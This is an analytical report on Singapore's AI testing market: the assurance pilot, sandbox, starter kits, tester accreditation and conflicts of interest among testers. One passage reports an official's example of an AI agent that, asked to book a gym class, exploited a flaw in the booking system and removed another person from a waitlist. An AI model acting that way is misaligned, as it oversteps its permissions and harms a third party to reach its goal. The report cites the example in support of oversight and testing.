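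The evidence for looking inside an application is firmer, because SoftServe found correct recommendations that rested on wrong facts. One such case proves that a test of final outputs can miss a fault, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The evidence for checking LLM judges against people is stronger still, but most of it comes from outside the pilot. Lee and colleagues supported their correction with mathematical proofs, simulations and tests on real evaluation data.

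## What a market for AI testers needs

The case for a market in AI testing is spread across the foundation's reports and the minister's remarks, and Ong's recorded statements do not make it. It rests on four premises:

1. Companies will use generative AI widely for important work only if people trust it.
2. Tests by outsiders can supply that trust.
3. Companies cannot easily tell a good tester from a bad one.
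4. Shared methods and accreditation would help them choose.

### How well the premises hold up

AI Verify Foundation included something close to the first premise among the pilot's "core beliefs". It held that wide adoption requires applications to work much more reliably than the general-purpose models underneath them. The pilot did not test this belief, and its participants are poor evidence for it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, at least for selected users, so their deployers had apparently not waited for an outside test. But most of those applications had a person checking for mistakes, and trust may matter more once a company wants to remove that person. The pilot would also have missed companies that gave up on AI because they distrusted it, since they had no application to enter.

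Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* gives two reasons for the second premise: outside testing finds blind spots, and it builds trust among users and other stakeholders. Resaro sells such tests, and the paper describes one it ran with IMDA on a Singapore Airlines search assistant. The pilot gives the first reason some support. In the published case study of Changi General Hospital, SoftServe reported that a recommendation was sometimes right even though the application had extracted a fact wrongly. Checking only the recommendation would miss that error. The second reason is weaker, because users can hardly trust a result they never see. Unless deployers publish at least a summary of their results, testers are mostly selling fault-finding, which is useful but closer to consultancy than to assurance.

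The third premise is the most convincing. In *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, Md Nur quotes Josephine Teo as saying in May 2026 that companies "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" According to EDB, the foundation's explanation was that nobody had clearly defined a qualified testing firm and that technical testers were in short supply. If a report lists no faults, the application may be good or the test may have been poor, and a buyer who could tell the difference would have less need to hire a tester. Careful testers may then lose work to careless ones, who can charge less for a report that looks much the same.

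Some buyers are better able to judge a test than this suggests. The hospital's experts prepared the correct answers for their own test, and a large bank has staff who can question a tester's methods. A small company with one chatbot probably has no such staff, and it would benefit most from the help described in the fourth premise.

### What the participants asked for

Pilot participants made four kinds of request, which AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out in its last chapter.

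| Request | What participants wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Training on the risks, and chances to share experience | Published case studies and events |
| Standards | Agreement on what to test and how | Starter kits and a proposed international standard |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition of testers | The AI Tester Accreditation Programme |
| Automation | Testing tools that are cheaper and easier to connect | Tests from the draft starter kit, built into Moonshot |

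Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of setting up tests, especially for organisations without large security budgets or much expertise in language models. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted standards to make results from different tools and vendors comparable. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro wanted accreditation of both vendors and their methods. All four people the foundation quotes in that chapter work for testing firms, so the chapter is better evidence of what sellers want than of what buyers would pay for.

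### Same system, two testers, same outcome

Participants summed up comparability as "same system, two testers = same outcome". If two testers reach different outcomes for the same system, a buyer cannot know whether a good score reflects the application or the choice of tester. A deployer could also choose the firm most likely to pass its application.

Even two honest firms that use identical methods will not always agree, because each tests only a sample. Suppose an application fails in 4% of cases, and it passes the test if it fails in no more than 5% of the cases tried. Two firms each draw their own 100 cases at random and score them perfectly. Each firm has about a 79% chance of passing the application, so the chance that one passes it and the other fails it is:

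**2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33**

The two firms would reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time. If each tested 1,000 cases, they would disagree about one time in ten. "Same outcome" must therefore mean agreement within a stated margin of error, and a score close to the pass mark needs a larger sample. Real tests can also disagree for other reasons. In three of the pilot's use cases, participants had trouble repeating their results.

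### Starter kits and a proposed standard

In May 2025, IMDA released a draft starter kit for testing AI applications and took comments until 25 June, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. AI Verify Foundation built tests for these risks into Moonshot, according to its *Starter Kit Cookbooks*.

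The final version, published in January 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, added bias in decision making. Its use is voluntary. IMDA advises companies to choose the relevant risks and set pass marks, then test the whole application and its parts, and then compare the results with the pass marks. It also recommends repeating tests to see whether the results are stable.

The kit would make tests more alike, but it leaves much undecided. IMDA suggests at least 100 to 200 prompts for a wide topic, which by the calculation above would often be too few for two testers to agree on a borderline case. IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. This is sensible, but it lets a deployer pass by setting an easy target, so a reported pass is of little use unless the target is reported too.

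Shared test questions would help too, and IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some common situations. Its own question sets on Singapore's facts, law and undesirable content were still in development in January 2026. It recommends no common benchmark for bias or data leakage because those risks depend too much on the application, so testers would have to agree on a procedure instead.

In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, and hosted a meeting of the responsible committee from 20 to 24 April. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), from IMDA and the government's enterprise development agency, EnterpriseSG, presents the proposal as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Benchmarking should be easier to standardise than red-teaming, since testers can use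 the same questions and scoring rules. Red-teaming depends on the attacker's skill and imagination, so two good teams may find different weaknesses. A standard could still require both teams to report what they tried and for how long.

On 14 October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for testing AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf. The kit has four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. More than 20 deployers and testers contributed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

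Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checks only the outcome might count such a booking as a success, so testers also have to check which tools the agent used and whether it stayed within its permissions. The pilot's advice to look inside an application is even more important for agents.

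### The sandbox

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox began on 7 July 2025. It kept most of the pilot's ground rules and, like the pilot, does not certify applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*, the foundation introduces deployers to testers, each deployer picks a partner after commercial discussions, and the pair has three months to finish the tests and a case study.

An application also had to make a "net new contribution" to what IMDA and the foundation already knew, for instance by covering a new industry or a risk that the pilot had neglected. That rule is good for collecting lessons, but it gives applicants little reason to repeat a familiar test with a second firm, which is how the foundation could find out whether testers agree.

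By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total almost certainly includes the pilot, because Md Nur dates the count from February 2025, when the pilot began, and the pilot's 17 applications plus the 13 in the latest group of case studies make 30. The sandbox itself therefore seems to have added 13 applications in about ten months, whereas the pilot covered 17 in four months.

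The new group included a legal research tool, an accounting application that uses agents, and a voicebot that trains medical students in empathy. Fourtitude, whose customer service chatbot AIDX had tested in the pilot, returned with a customer support chatbot and a different tester, Dynamo AI. If the two firms tested the same product, comparing their results could show roughly how far testers agree, although the product may have changed between tests. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the results are confidential.

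### Accrediting the testers

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The foundation runs it and assesses firms on five points, listed in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*:

- **Technical competence:** the firm can deliver the specific tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications.
- **Good standing:** it has a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
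- **Finances:** it is financially sustainable.
- **Operations:** it has the staff and capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope:** its abilities match the business it declares.

Application and accreditation are both free. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. The short term suits a field in which methods quickly become outdated. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to possible customers.

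The programme officially launched on 14 October 2026 with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young had also shown early interest but are not in the first batch, which may mean only that they have not applied yet.

According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), Ng said the programme recognises firms for specific skills. Accreditation therefore does not mean that a firm can test every kind of AI system, and buyers need to know what each firm's accreditation covers. Neither the foundation's launch notice nor the press reports on the launch give that detail. It is especially important for agents, because IMDA published its guidance on testing them the day it announced the first five firms.

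The foundation also warns that an assessment does not cover later changes to an application. If a company hires an accredited tester in March and switches to a new model in April, the March report may be of little use in judging the application customers use after the switch.

### Who pays the tester and who writes the norms

A tester chosen and paid by its client has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. In the sandbox, the deployer chooses the tester and pays any fee.

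The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other technicians recheck some of the readings. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the auditing changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

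AI deployers have less reason to pressure their testers than the Gujarat plants had, since the tests are voluntary and the results private. A deployer that wants to find its faults gains nothing from a flattering report. But if the market succeeds, customers and regulators will start to rely on these reports, which will make a good result worth money and worsen the conflict of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold those who build and use algorithms to account, and that much depends on how the institutions around the audits work.

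The foundation's five published criteria support the claim that accredited testers are competent, but they do not mention independence from clients. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion nonetheless said that accreditation lets testers prove "there is independence" as well as competence. The foundation could partly close this gap by requiring testers to disclose their other business with a client and by paying a second firm to repeat a few randomly chosen tests. The repeated tests would also show how often testers agree.

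The other conflict concerns the standard for judging testers. All five accredited firms were testers in the pilot, and together they worked on nine of its 17 applications. IMDA drew on the pilot when it wrote the starter kit, in which it also thanks AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan for their help. The foundation now uses the kit to judge testers' competence. These firms may find it easier than newcomers to meet a standard based partly on their own methods.

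Resaro's position is the most delicate because, as a premier member of the foundation, it has a representative on the Governing Committee. April Chin, its co-chief executive, called the company both a premier member and "an independent AI assurance provider" in remarks reported by TechNode Global. Nothing suggests that the foundation favoured Resaro, or that the committee decides on applications. Even so, when a firm helps to advise its own accreditor, someone other than the firm should also vouch for its independence.

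Testers have a similar role abroad. The working group listed in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* includes Sebastian Hallensleben of Resaro, along with people from Microsoft, Mozilla and the British government.

It was reasonable for IMDA to consult the testing firms when it wrote the guidance. Few people outside those firms know how to test these applications, so norms written without them would probably be worse. IMDA also consulted banks, hospitals, an airline and many other companies that buy or build AI. But this does not justify having the same organisation gather the testers' advice and then accredit them. The Singapore Accreditation Council, which began a programme for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025, could accredit the testers instead. The foundation could then go on working closely with them on methods.

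### Signs of demand

The foundation's pilot reports and sandbox pages give the numbers of participants and hours of work, but not the prices testers charge, how many clients buy a second test, or how many tests companies arrange without the foundation's help.

Any prices from the programme would be hard to interpret, because a company that accepts a free or subsidised test may not want one at full price. AI Verify Foundation said some testers had worked for free and that it expected them to seek paid work from later tests. The foundation and IMDA were also working towards paying part of deployers' fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore.

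There are a few signs of real interest in testing. Some pairs in the pilot had found each other without the foundation's help. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS took part in the pilot and came back for the sandbox, which suggests they found the first round useful, though none worked with the same tester again. Resaro has also formed a partnership with Temus, a technology services company, to bring testing to Temus's clients, but the partnership announcement is not evidence of sales.

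The accreditation programme may make demand harder to measure, because the foundation will keep introducing accredited firms to customers. Better evidence of demand would be the number of companies that paid full price for a test without an introduction, then paid for another after changing their application.
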